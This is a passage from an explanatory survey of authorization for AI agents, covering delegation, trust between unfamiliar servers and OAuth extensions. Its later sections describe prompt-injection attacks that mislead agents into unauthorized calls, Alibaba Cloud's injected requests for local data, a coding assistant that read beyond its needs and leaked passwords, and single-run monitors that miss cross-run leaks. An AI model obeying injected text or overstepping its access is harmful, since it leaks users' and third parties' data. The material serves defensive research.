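Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, propose keeping their live record of delegations in the system that already holds a company's access rules. They treat each delegation as a contract with conditions. For instance, an employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent runs inside the company's network.

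Their design uses relationship-based access control, in which people, agents and documents form a graph and the connections between them determine access. If Users(*o*, *r*) is the set of parties with relationship *r* to object *o*, the basic check asks whether user *u* belongs to it:

Check(*u*, *r*, *o*) is true when *u* ∈ Users(*o*, *r*)

Google's Zanzibar system checks permissions at large scale. Ibrahim and Li build on OpenFGA, a similar open-source system that also supports conditions. They add relationships for delegation and scope while leaving a company's existing rules unchanged. An agent's request succeeds only if both the existing rules and the delegation allow it.

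Suppose the employer's rules let the account manager see only customers in her region. Her assistant would inherit that restriction, and the task could narrow its access further. If she moved to another region during a long task, the next check would reflect the change without a new token. A Mission could produce the same result only if the decision point also checked the employer's current rules, as McGuinness intends.

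Ibrahim and Li prove that their overlay preserves the existing policy and that its agent authorizations are sound. These proofs support their claim that a company could add agents without rebuilding its access rules. They also measured the overlay's overhead on large synthetic permission models, but these are weaker evidence about real companies, whose records of who works on what may be incomplete or out of date. Somebody must also decide which resources a task requires, as with a Mission.

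### Who turns the request into rules

Both designs depend on someone turning "prepare a renewal brief" into permissions. McGuinness leaves this to each authorization server, so two servers may derive different permissions from the same proposal. He argues that OAuth servers already differ in how much they grant for the same scope, and that other parties only need to interpret the resulting list.

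He recommends that the server start from the permissions the agent proposes and remove any that company policy doesn't allow. The same proposal and policy should then produce the same list each time, which an auditor can check. A server that uses a language model to derive permissions from the goal isn't guaranteed to do this. But proposing permissions requires the agent to predict what it will need, which Alice's assistant couldn't do on Monday when she asked it to plan a picnic.

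For tasks like that, McGuinness suggests limits that hold whatever the details turn out to be, such as read-only access to one customer's invoices or a maximum payment. Such limits suit the renewal brief because the customer is known from the start. They are harder to set for the picnic, where "any park, up to $50" might cover bookings that Alice would never want.

Somebody also has to translate each tool call into an AuthZEN request. A rule about customers can't be applied unless the translation specifies which argument of the call identifies the customer. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes COAZ, a standard way to describe this mapping. Slides from the MCP Dev Summit (2026) show a mapping for a customer record, in which the tool's description labels the action "read" and takes the customer's identifier from the call's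 arguments.

In the slides, the tool's author "declares how it should be judged". The author usually knows the tool best, but a dishonest operator could label a bulk export as a read, so a company would have to review mappings from servers it didn't trust. McGuinness would also store a hash of the tool catalogue when the user approves the task, and refuse or seek new approval if the catalogue changed. That catches a rewritten description, but not a tool whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same.

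COAZ also does not give actions and resources standard names. Auto De Medeiros (2026), in *Updated COAZ proposal*, observed that this seemed deliberate, although some members of the working group wanted standard names. Without them, an employer that writes a rule about "read" for one server may have to write another about "fetch" for the next. The OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ* announces that the group has since published the work as two drafts, one for a general framework and one for applying it to MCP.

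### Delay and outages

A decision point adds a network trip to each check unless it runs inside the tool server. Running it there is faster, but every tool server then needs up-to-date Missions and rules. Decision points can also keep copies of this information for a short time. McGuinness suggests that a company might limit the age of these copies to 30 seconds for high-risk work. With that limit, a decision point could keep approving calls for up to 30 seconds after someone revoked the Mission.

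As with token exchange, the delay would barely affect most agents, but it would matter more for one that makes hundreds of calls in quick succession.

An outage is a bigger problem. If the decision point is unavailable, or its copy of a Mission is too old, McGuinness requires the enforcement point to refuse consequential calls. Refusing is sensible for payments, but the account manager might lose access to her customer's record an hour before the meeting. The employer could classify some reads as low-risk so that they don't depend on the decision point, but then nobody would compare those reads with the task.

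### More approvals or broader ones

An approved Mission can replace several consent screens, because the account manager approves both tool servers at once and the assistant renews its tokens without asking her again. But McGuinness recommends a separate Mission for each task, and an agent that needs anything its Mission doesn't list has to get new approval. Narrow Missions could therefore bring back consent fatigue. Broader ones would require fewer approvals but restore much of the excess authority that Missions were meant to remove.

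Some extra approvals can come from sources other than the user. The OpenID Foundation announced in June 2026 that the AuthZEN group had adopted a draft for requesting and tracking approvals, risk assessments and other conditions that a decision may depend on. A company could use it to send a request to the manager responsible for the data, or to have software approve routine additions. Each automatic approval saves someone a prompt, but it also means that the company's policy determines what counts as part of the task, rather than the user.

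### A service that sees every action

Unlike AAuth's person server, a decision point receives details of each consequential call, including who made it, what it would do and which record it would access. McGuinness also requires a log entry for every such decision. The log shows an investigator exactly which accounts the assistant opened, but it also gives the employer a detailed record of the employee's work.

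McGuinness would store a hash of each call's arguments in the main log instead of the arguments themselves. A company that needs the originals for investigations must store them separately, under stricter access controls. Tool servers could also run their own decision points, so that no single one handled every call. Their operators could still match records of the same task, because every token for a task carries the same Mission identifier. McGuinness chose a shared identifier deliberately, because using a different one at each service would protect privacy but make tasks harder to audit across services.

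Employers already monitor how staff use customer records, so the account manager may have little reason to expect privacy in that work. The freelancer, however, would have to run a decision point herself or rely on a company that could see nearly everything her agent did for her clients.

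## Disagreement over trust between parties that have never met

Missions and per-call checks help only after somebody has decided which servers and programs to rely on, and the freelancer has nobody to decide that for her. Suppose she asks her assistant for freight prices, and it finds a suitable tool server in an MCP registry, a public catalogue of such servers. She has never heard of the server's operator, who has never heard of her assistant. Engineers disagree about whether such parties can safely exchange authority, and about who should vouch for them.

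South points out that a registry helps an agent find a server but gives neither side a reason to trust the other. The agent has to determine whether it can trust the authorization server that the tool server names. The authorization server has to determine whether the program asking for access is the one it claims to be. If the tool server accepts tokens from outside issuers, it also has to determine whether it can trust the issuer. It can download the issuer's public keys and verify a signature, but anyone can set up an issuer and sign tokens correctly.

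The freelancer bears much of the risk, since a fake sign-in page could collect her password and an impostor client could read her account. South suggests that the agent ask for her approval on a trusted device before it connects. She would then make the decision, but she knows no more about the server than the agent does.

### Why Dynamic Client Registration left the problem open

OAuth's designers tried to solve the server's half of the problem with Dynamic Client Registration. *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Registration* (Richer, 2015) lets a client either describe itself or present a software statement, which is a description signed by an issuer that vouches for its contents.

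Parecki (2026) explains in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* that an authorization server can't distinguish a genuine client from an impostor that copies its name and logo, and shows the same consent screen for both. The server requires a password or passkey from a person who claims to be Alice, but never requires comparable proof from a registering client.

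Server operators also had practical reasons to dislike the method. Every registration adds a record, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers noted in August 2025 that using Claude Desktop on both Windows and a Mac creates two. An administrator might see thousands of records for one application. If the server deletes old ones, the next user of a deleted client sees an error page, and the client isn't notified. Parecki says clients therefore tend to register again at every login, which creates more records. Alpic's *The July 2026 MCP release changes how AI assistants sign users into MCP apps* says Google and GitHub don't offer dynamic registration because of the operating cost and the risk of abuse.

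Software statements could have supplied the missing proof. But the 2015 standard doesn't specify how to create one, what it should contain or how to manage the keys. Each community would have had to settle those details and then persuade every developer and server operator to adopt them. Curity's *Dynamic Trust for AI Agents* contrasts AI agents with communities like open banking, which commonly have an accreditation body that checks whether clients meet set conditions. That check gives a bank a reason to accept an unfamiliar app. AI agents don't necessarily have such a body. This suggests that the cryptography was adequate and that software statements mainly lacked an institution with the standing to issue them.

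In 2025, MCP's maintainers proposed a version that needs no such institution. The assistant's developer would sign the user in through its own service, then issue a short-lived signed statement for that copy of the program. The authorization server would check the signature against keys the developer publishes. An impostor on the freelancer's laptop would have to break into the developer's systems or get past its sign-in, which would make impersonation considerably harder. But the developer would be vouching for its own software, and a server with no prior relationship with the developer would have no more basis for trusting it than before.

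### What the current answers prove

| Answer | Who vouches | What a successful check proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a domain | The domain's owner | The owner published this description of the client | Whether the description is honest |
| Signed metadata | The holder of a signing key | Nobody has altered the document since | Why anyone should trust that key |
| OpenID Federation | A trust anchor both sides accept | The other party is a member, and these are its keys | How the member behaves |
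| Attested workload | Whoever runs the infrastructure | A particular program is running there | What the program will do |
| Employer's identity provider | The employer | The employer approved this connection | Anything about parties it hasn't dealt with |
| Agent's own key | The agent | The same agent has come back | Who is behind it |

### Domain names

When an authorization server fetches a client's description from a web address, the address identifies the domain that published it. The client still chooses its own name and logo, and Parecki and Smith acknowledge in their November 2026 draft that a malicious client can copy those of a better-known one. Attackers can also register look-alike domains, and Parecki gives the example of one who uses acme-login.com to impersonate acme.com. If a developer lets a domain expire, whoever gets it next can take over the client's identity.

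Parecki answers that a domain at least gives the server something to base a policy on. The draft suggests an extra warning for the first 100 users of a client, more warnings for recently registered domains, or showing only the host name until somebody has reviewed the client. A server could relax these measures as users approved a domain's clients without incident. These precautions are sensible, but 100 is only an illustrative figure, and Parecki and Smith give no evidence that later users are any safer. Parecki also concedes that a server with no domain policy is roughly as exposed to impersonation as it was under Dynamic Client Registration.

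The assistant has even less information when it judges an authorization server. HTTPS and the issuer check can confirm which server the assistant is dealing with, but not that it should have contacted that server in the first place.

### Signatures and federations

Signed metadata stays reliable even if an attacker takes over the website that hosts it, provided the operator keeps the signing key elsewhere. But a dishonest operator can sign its metadata too, and a client that has never dealt with the operator has no reason to trust its key.

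OpenID Federation links the key to a third party that the client already trusts. Hedberg, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *OpenID Federation 1.1*, call this party a trust anchor. If the freelancer's assistant and the freight-price server belonged to the same federation, the assistant could check the server in four steps:

1. The server publishes a signed statement containing its public keys and naming the body directly above it, such as a trade association.
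2. The association signs a statement about the server that includes the server's keys, and the trust anchor signs one about the association.
3. The assistant follows these statements up to the trust anchor and verifies each signature.
4. It applies the federation's policy to the server's description of itself. The association can override parts of that description.

An authorization server could check the assistant in the same way, so a federation addresses both halves of the problem. The fourth step also lets another party influence how a member describes itself, which isn't possible when the member just publishes a document at its own domain.

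Each party may join several federations, but two parties with no trust anchor in common still can't establish trust through them. Research and academic federations have used this kind of mechanism for over a decade, and newer deployments include open finance in Australia and digital wallets in Italy. Those communities had regulators or established associations to decide who could join. Tool servers for agents come from every industry, and no equivalent body covers them all.

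Membership is also limited evidence that a party can be trusted. Hedberg and colleagues write that confidence in a member's security, reliability and integrity is "largely beyond the scope" of their specification. Trust marks, which are signed statements that a member meets an accreditation authority's requirements, address this more directly. But a mark is only as reliable as the authority's checks, and a trust anchor can let anyone issue a given type of mark.

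IETF's *AuthZ Sharing for Agents* (2026) describes another approach, in which clients add signed claims to their metadata documents in a standard format, W3C Verifiable Credentials. A server would still need a reason to trust whoever signed the claims.

### Attested programs

Workload attestation identifies a program by where and how it is running. With SPIFFE, a service inside a company's infrastructure checks a program's properties before giving it a short-lived credential. Kasselman and colleagues base their recommendations for agents partly on WIMSE, an IETF architecture for workload identity across several systems.

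This is strong evidence inside one company, which controls the machines and can inspect them. As Hardt objected, it doesn't extend well to other companies, and South explains that an outside party can't inspect the agent's host environment. The freight-price operator would have to trust the host's report, and a program on the freelancer's laptop may have no host to provide one.

A third party that already controls the platform can vouch for software on a large scale, as Google and Apple do on phones. An app can use their services to obtain an attestation that it is genuine, then prove that it holds the matching private key. Curity observes that if the attestation includes the client's metadata, the authorization server has to trust only the attester. Desktop programs are harder to vouch for. Parecki writes that desktop platforms currently provide no attestation for apps, while Curity lists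 Macs with Apple's own chips among the devices that can support it. Even if Curity is right, agents on most other computers lack this protection.

### Employers and agents' own keys

With ID-JAG, an employer's identity provider introduces the two parties beforehand, so they are no longer strangers.

An agent can also vouch for itself by signing with its own key. The signature lets a server recognize a returning agent and build a record of its behaviour, but no record exists on the first visit. In Web Bot Auth, an IETF proposal, agents sign their web requests so that sites can distinguish responsible agent platforms from anonymous bots. South treats this as a baseline for browsing public pages, separate from permission to use private data.

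KYAPay, another protocol South describes, is meant for an agent's first visit to a service. It puts verified identity details and payment information into one token, so the agent can open an account and pay at once. That may satisfy the freight-price operator, which mainly wants to be paid, but it doesn't help the freelancer judge whether the prices are accurate or what the operator will do with her queries.

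### Identity and the decision to trust

An operator could be exactly who it claims to be and still sell its customers' queries to their competitors. It could control its domain, sign its metadata, belong to a federation and run its software on attested machines, so it would pass every check even though the freelancer shouldn't use it.

Some of the answers do include a decision about trust, such as an employer's approval, a trust mark or a server's policy on domains. In each case, somebody has judged whether the other party is trustworthy, which cryptography can't establish. AI companies make a similar judgment when they choose which tool servers to list in their catalogues, though a server's behaviour can change after the review.

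Curity concludes that servers must restrict who can register, and calls a fully open ecosystem with no prior or shared trust "utopian" from a security viewpoint. In *MCP Server Identity Model*, Gupta similarly advises companies to choose tool servers from a fixed, administrator-controlled list, and to let agents connect to servers they discover themselves only when little is at stake. Gupta describes fixed lists as the default for companies but gives no figures. If that is accurate, many companies are avoiding connections to unfamiliar servers rather than making those connections safe.

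Parecki is more hopeful, noting that Mastodon users already expect any client to work with any server. He thinks domain names can support the same openness in MCP as servers learn which domains to trust. The web is a good precedent, since people visit unfamiliar sites every day. But an unfamiliar tool server can do more damage through an agent than an unfamiliar website usually can through a browser, because a browser keeps different sites' data apart, while an agent's model may read text from all its servers together.

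How much this matters depends on what the parties exchange. If the freelancer opens a new account with a small prepaid balance, and her assistant has no access to her clients' files during the task, neither side has much to lose, so domain names and payment are probably enough. But the customer-records vendor still needs an introduction, as it did with AAuth, before it hands over data that others have entrusted to it.

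### Evidence that could settle the matter

Both sides argue mainly from how the protocols work, without measurements of how often impersonation succeeds. A useful study would compare authorization servers that apply a domain policy with servers that accept any client's address. If impersonation were equally common at both, Parecki's case for domains as a basis for trust would be much weaker.

It would be hard to measure the improvement over Dynamic Client Registration, because a server that can't detect impostors can't count them. Researchers could instead show volunteers consent screens with genuine and look-alike host names and record their mistakes. A similar experiment could test how often people notice that a tool server has directed them to an unfamiliar authorization server.

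Developers tested whether nine implementations of OpenID Federation worked together in Amsterdam in February 2026, but compatible software doesn't show that rivals would accept a common authority. Better evidence that they would is a federation in which competing AI companies and tool vendors relied on a trust anchor that none of them controlled. It would also have to admit small developers at a reasonable cost and be willing to expel a large member that broke its rules.

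## Disagreement over what authorization can do about a misled agent

A trustworthy tool server can still pass on text from an untrustworthy source. If a stranger's instructions in a market report lead the account manager's assistant to open the three extra accounts, the access is still valid under OAuth. Some engineers would call this a failure of the model and say that authorization can only limit the damage. Others would call it a failure of authorization, because the stranger gained influence over customer records without anyone granting it to him.

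Who should fix the problem depends on whether the model or the authorization is at fault. If the model is at fault, its developer has to train it to ignore the text that misled it, and permissions only limit the damage in the meantime. If authorization is at fault, the software around the model should have refused the requests, however easily the model was misled.

### The case for each view

Those who blame the model can point out that the customer-records server was set up to accept such requests, and that refusing them would also block a legitimate price comparison. Some harm involves no request. If a market report causes the assistant to omit a rival's figures from the brief, there is no tool call to refuse. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls, doesn't address attacks on the text an agent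 writes.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey from November 2026, states the other side's case well. It distinguishes information that helps an agent make a permitted choice from authority to change what is permitted. In its example, an agent may send a summary to one partner contact. A trusted directory can identify that contact as Alice, since this only settles a choice the user has already allowed. If a retrieved document contains a request to copy in Bob, sending him the summary would need new authority, so the mail shouldn't go out even if the document misleads the model.

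Zhou and Zhang also show how a correct rule can get lost. The user's policy names Alice and the summary, but the system issues a credential that permits sending mail without specifying either. The mail service validates the credential correctly and delivers the summary to Bob. This is an authorization failure because the policy stated limits that the credential omitted. Similarly, if a request concerns one customer, an OAuth scope for reading accounts omits that limit.

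Limits on access also help when nobody is attacking. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file, read far more of the computer's settings than it needed, and leaked live passwords.

### What each defense checks

Zhou and Zhang group recent defenses by the part of the problem they control. The table applies their comparison to the three extra accounts:

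| What the defense checks | Example | Effect on the three requests | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is calling, and for whom | SAGA, which controls contact between agents | None, if the assistant may read every account | Narrow limits set elsewhere |
| The tool and its arguments | Progent | Refuses them if its rules name one customer | Rules that fit the task |
| Whether the call serves the task | Task Shield | Refuses them if they seem irrelevant to the brief | A sound judgment of relevance |
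| Where the data came from | CaMeL | Can refuse them if the account numbers came from the market report | Accurate labels and release rules |

McGuinness's Missions check both the arguments and the task.

Identity checks are the least effective control against a misled agent. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested several kinds of control one layer at a time. All 151 attempts to use a tool outside the caller's role failed. But 96 of 206 prompt-injection requests succeeded, and the identity and attestation layers stopped none of them, because each request was for a permitted tool and for data the caller was allowed to use. The test scored requests partly with a random number, so the exact success rate means little, but the reason for the failures applies much more widely.

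### Attack success and lost work

In Progent (2025), a model writes a list of permitted tools and arguments for each task, and ordinary code checks every call against it. In CaMeL (2025), one model writes a program from the user's request alone. A second model reads untrusted text but can't call tools, and an interpreter tracks where each value came from.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested both on 57 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, workplace chat and travel while reading text that may contain an attacker's instructions. The 389 attack cases adapted to each defense. Another model rewrote the injected text over six rounds, and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. The first three columns of results show tasks completed when there was no attack:

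| Agent's model | Tasks completed, no defense | With Progent | With CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defense | With Progent | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
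| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Both defenses worked well for the models that were most easily misled. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed by 4 to 11 percentage points, and CaMeL reduced it by 25 to 51.

The table also supports the view that the model is to blame. With no defense, replacing GPT-4o-mini with Claude Haiku 4.5 cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 52.4% to 1.8%, and the agent completed slightly more tasks.

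That resistance may fail against a more determined attacker, though. Ma and colleagues cite research in which attackers with ample resources and full knowledge of a defense beat many published defenses more than 90% of the time. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports that attacks on four models succeeded on average 90.55% of the time in one agent design and 79.05% in the other. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they were better at following complex instructions. If a company relies only on a model's resistance, its security therefore depends on which attacks it faces.

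The best reported result comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which describes a system that enforces limits at a boundary around the model. On Agent Security Bench, none of 2,000 attacks succeeded against any of five models, and the agents completed 83.6% to 94.2% of their tasks. Without the system, attacks succeeded 49.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 85.4% against Qwen3.7-Plus. But tasks in that benchmark take one step and involve about three tools, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that works for hours across several servers.

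### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Progent and CaMeL work best when someone can predict from the user's request what the agent will need. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 harder tasks that all require this, with an average of seven steps and 33 available tools. Each task also includes at least one outside instruction that the agent should follow, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. An agent can't complete these tasks if its defense treats every outside instruction as an attack.

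Ma and colleagues ran Progent on them too. With GPT-4o-mini, it cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 59.1% to 12.7%, but the task completion rate fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the completion rate fell from 36.7% to 1.7%. They didn't test CaMeL, because it would have needed extensive new policies, but they report that it completed no tasks in Li and colleagues' tests.

A newer system called ROPE did much better. It tracks the origin of only a call's sensitive arguments, such as a payment's recipient, and blocks the call if they came from untrusted text. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 43.3% of the tasks and let 2.9% of adaptive attacks through. Several of the researchers who ran this comparison also built ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

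Studies also disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task completion. Ma and colleagues found that it lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate by about 30 points, while *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a drop of only 4 points with the same model. *Ajar* included 40 office tasks that Ma and colleagues left out, which may explain part of the gap. CaMeL has to write its program before any tool returns results, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that it needs a description of what each tool returns to be reasonably useful. A company could write these descriptions for its own tools, but an agent that has just discovered a server depends on that server's operator to supply them.

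Vague requests are also easier to exploit. With no defense, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 43.3% of cases where the user had specified everything, and in 87.5% where the user had let whatever the agent read determine what it should do. The second figure comes from only four tasks, but agents are most useful for requests like these.

### Permissions that stay open

When an attack fails because the model ignored it, the permission is still there for the next attacker to use. Sharma and colleagues measured this by testing each defense on thousands of calls that AgentDojo's 97 tasks didn't need and recording which ones it would have allowed.

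In one task, an agent has to read a landlord's notice and raise a standing rent payment to 1,200. Progent allowed the correct amount and three wrong ones, while CaMeL refused all four.

Across all the tasks, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the rules or judging the calls, the results were:

| Defense | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Benchmark attacks it would permit | Tasks completed without and with it |
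|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4%, 89.0% |

The first four are too close to rank by the calls they allowed, but they differ greatly in how much work they prevented. Progent and AC4A left nearly the same amount of excess permission, but AC4A reduced task completion by 35 points, while Progent did not reduce it at all.

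Sharma and colleagues also scored two ideal lists of permitted actions. A list of only the tools each task needed, roughly equivalent to a well-chosen OAuth scope, would permit 99 of the 609 attacks. A list of the exact calls each task needed, including their arguments, would permit one, so the right authorization rule would have stopped nearly every attack in this benchmark regardless of what the model did.

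This is the best evidence for the authorization side, but Sharma and colleagues wrote both lists from the benchmark's own solutions, which nobody has for a new task. Even the exact list blocked at least one necessary call in 21 of the 92 tasks they could grade. The practical dispute is therefore about whether anyone can write such rules before the agent has done the work. The results on open-ended tasks suggest that current systems mostly can't.

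### Alibaba Cloud's requests to visiting agents

Sometimes the misleading text comes from the service itself. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that, as part of its anti-abuse measures, Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions. The company says it will stop.

Identity checks wouldn't have protected an agent inclined to comply, because the prompts came from the genuine company. A narrow OAuth scope wouldn't have helped either. It limits what the agent can do with an Alibaba Cloud account, but the data was on the user's side. A list of approved destinations would also have failed if the agent had to send Alibaba Cloud something to use its services.

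Restricting the agent's environment would have reduced the damage. An agent confined to one project folder can't hand over files from the rest of the computer. Checking where data came from could also have stopped local files from leaving without the user's approval, even though the destination was familiar.

The operating instructions are harder to protect. They are already in the model's input, so file permissions can't keep the model from reading them. Only a check on outgoing messages, or the model's refusal to reveal them, would have kept them private.

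### When every step is allowed

Narrow permissions still help against a harmful sequence of permitted steps because they allow fewer sequences. If the assistant can read only one customer's account, no sequence of calls can leak another's. But the renewal brief requires access to both the contract and the market-data supplier, and that access is enough to leak the contract's price.

Tracking the data can prevent this leak. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give everything an agent reads a label (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of parties who may see it and *t* is how far the system trusts it. When the agent combines two pieces of information, the result gets the stricter limits of both:

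(*R*, *t*) ∧ (*R*′, *t*′) = (*R* ∩ *R*′, min(*t*, *t*′))

Suppose only the account manager's company may see the contract. Once the assistant has read it, the supplier is no longer in *R*, so the system blocks any query that would send the price to the supplier. McGuinness conceded that his Missions can't express this kind of rule.

But labels only get stricter, so the system would also block a harmless query about average industry prices. It can't determine whether the contract influenced the query's wording. The assistant could look up market prices before opening the contract, unless it needs information from the contract to write the query.

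APPA offers several ways around such a block. A person or a fixed rule can approve that exact call, or approved software can remove the confidential details first. The agent can also read the contract in a separate branch that returns only an answer of a fixed form. Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, and agents completed 64.2% to 91% of their tasks. They acknowledge that hostile text could still make a branch return a false answer from the permitted list. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a single "yes" to whether a draft is approved for release can send confidential data out of the company.

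Other sequences cause harm through their combined effect, as when two agents each spend all of a shared budget. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent must reserve each purchase before making it. Retries complicate this because an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the order or trying another tool, whereas ordinary software repeats the same request, which the shop can recognize as a duplicate.

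In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on an open-weight model. It exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs, although every step was permitted. A guard that checked only whether actions matched the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that considered how the steps combined eliminated the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every type of failure they tried, which again shows that the results depend heavily on the model.

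They also prove that some violations can't be detected in any single run. Suppose a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free, but not why she is busy. Two calendars show the same free times, but one busy period is an ordinary meeting on the first and a confidential interview on the second. If the assistant offers Tuesday for the first calendar and Thursday for the second, either offer looks fine by itself, but the choice between them reveals something about why she is busy.

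Pandey and colleagues' rule compares two runs, *t* and *t*′. If both have the same purpose and other ordinary inputs, and the same permitted view of the sensitive data, they must disclose the same things:

low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)) ⇒ α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′))

Here hi is the sensitive data, *D* selects the part the agent may use, obs is what the agent discloses, and α keeps the details that matter to the policy. A single run can't break this rule, because it always matches itself. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore miss every violation. None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs. Even a monitor that compares runs can only estimate the risk, because a model's answers vary at random.

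A monitor could instead block every offer once the assistant has read the reasons, but then the assistant couldn't schedule anything. A narrower permission avoids this problem. If the calendar server returns only free and busy times, the assistant never sees the reasons and can't reveal them. This works because scheduling doesn't require the sensitive data. The assistant can't write the renewal brief without the contract, though, so narrowing its permissions can reduce what it might leak but can't remove the risk.

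## Disagreement over extending OAuth or replacing it

Narrower permissions, signed requests and approved tasks offer no protection until tool servers support them, and engineers also disagree about which protocol should carry them. Kasselman and colleagues want to apply and extend OAuth and related standards "rather than defining new protocols". Hardt starts from the premise that every agent has its own cryptographic identity, which OAuth doesn't give its clients. Both sides accept that OAuth has gaps, but they disagree about whether a few additions can fill them or would amount to a new protocol that still has OAuth's old constraints.

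### How close the additions come to AAuth

OAuth engineers have proposed rough counterparts to most parts of AAuth. Some are individual drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF and which have no formal standing there. Working groups have adopted others as their own work.

| Part of AAuth | Nearest counterpart around OAuth | Status of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| An identity that any server can check | Client ID Metadata Documents | OAuth group draft |
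| Signed requests | Tokens tied to a key through HTTP Message Signatures | Individual draft |
| Tool server's signed statement of the access it requires | Transaction Authorization Challenge | Individual draft |
| Approval that arrives later | CIBA | OpenID standard |
| Mission | McGuinness's Missions | Individual draft |
| Person server | Identity provider that issues ID-JAGs | OAuth group draft |

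The Transaction Authorization Challenge is especially close to AAuth. In DeCock's example, an agent with a valid token tries to wire $5,000. The bank's server refuses and returns a signed description of the transfer, which the client takes to the authorization server. That server finds the right person to approve the transfer and issues a token for exactly that transfer. Because the bank signed the description, the agent can't misrepresent what it is asking for. AAuth's resource token serves much the same purpose. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Bormann and colleagues, 2026) also uses the same signing standard as AAuth.

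An agent that supported all six counterparts would do most of what an AAuth agent does, but its developer would have to combine six documents written for different purposes. This is hard enough that *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides draft instructions for combining several OAuth extensions, covering identity across organizations, policy, evidence of consent and chains of delegation. A server that still has older clients must also keep accepting bearer tokens and authorization codes, which attackers can target.

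Those who favor extending OAuth answer that hardly anyone needs all six. For example, a service that already runs OAuth can support the Workload Authorization Grant by changing only the part of its authorization server that issues tokens. According to Anthropic's August draft, the tokens keep their format and tool servers continue to trust their authorization server. If a company's only problem is that its agents share one credential, this is much less work than adopting a new protocol.

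The person server has the weakest counterpart in OAuth, because the freelancer has no employer to set up ID-JAGs for her. Hardt's case is therefore much stronger for her than for the account manager.

### The June meeting

George Fletcher brought his count of 32 drafts in six months to the OAuth group on 1 June 2026. There were too many for one person to read, so he had asked Claude to find and evaluate them. The IETF's minutes record five categories:

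| Category | Fletcher's comment |
|---|---|
| Delegation mechanics | Seven drafts overlap; the group could try to combine them, unless it is too early |
| Agent identity | The identities that the WIMSE group is defining for running programs might be enough |
| Discovery and transport | OAuth's group could leave this to a separate effort |
| Audit and compliance | A gap, which another group might take on |
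| Adjacent and cross-cutting | Includes AAuth, which is entirely new work |

Every one of the 32 refers to existing specifications, though a reference can be a criticism.

The number of drafts is not a good measure of how badly OAuth serves agents. Fletcher himself asked how many of them anyone had deployed and how many an AI had generated, and one he had agreed to review turned out to have no substance. Bjorn Hjelm complained that people were offering solutions without agreeing on the problem. By August, the group had more than 70 individual drafts before it, according to one count that DeCock cites.

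Hardt proposed that each draft should define its problem and explain why nothing else can solve it. Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, one of the group's chairs, said documents the group had already adopted would come first, and newer ones would need discussion on the mailing list and people willing to implement them. These requirements probably favor small additions, since a company that sells an OAuth server can try one out in its next release. But they don't exclude AAuth, which already had its three deployments. Shekh-Yusef was willing to discuss AAuth within the OAuth group and decide afterwards whether it needed its own group.

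Kasselman distinguishes near-term repairs from infrastructure that takes nearly a decade to replace. On that view, both sides could be right, because companies could patch OAuth now while others build its successor. But both jobs need the same experts. Fletcher worried that a wider charter would achieve little if "the same three people" did all the work. His concern has some support, since Aaron Parecki co-authored Client ID Metadata Documents, ID-JAG, the signed-request draft, Kasselman's draft and the integration framework.

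### From the new charter to December

The OAuth group's proposed charter allows for either approach. The draft that the IETF (2026) circulated for comment until 31 May would have the group develop "new mechanisms or/and extensions" for agents that work on behalf of users, including across organizations. Its three milestones cover OAuth 2.1, Transaction Tokens and a format for digital credentials, and none is specific to agents. The first two are due at the IETF's steering group in December 2026. The steering group had not decided on the charter when it asked for comments, and in June the OAuth group was still treating the new charter as a future step.

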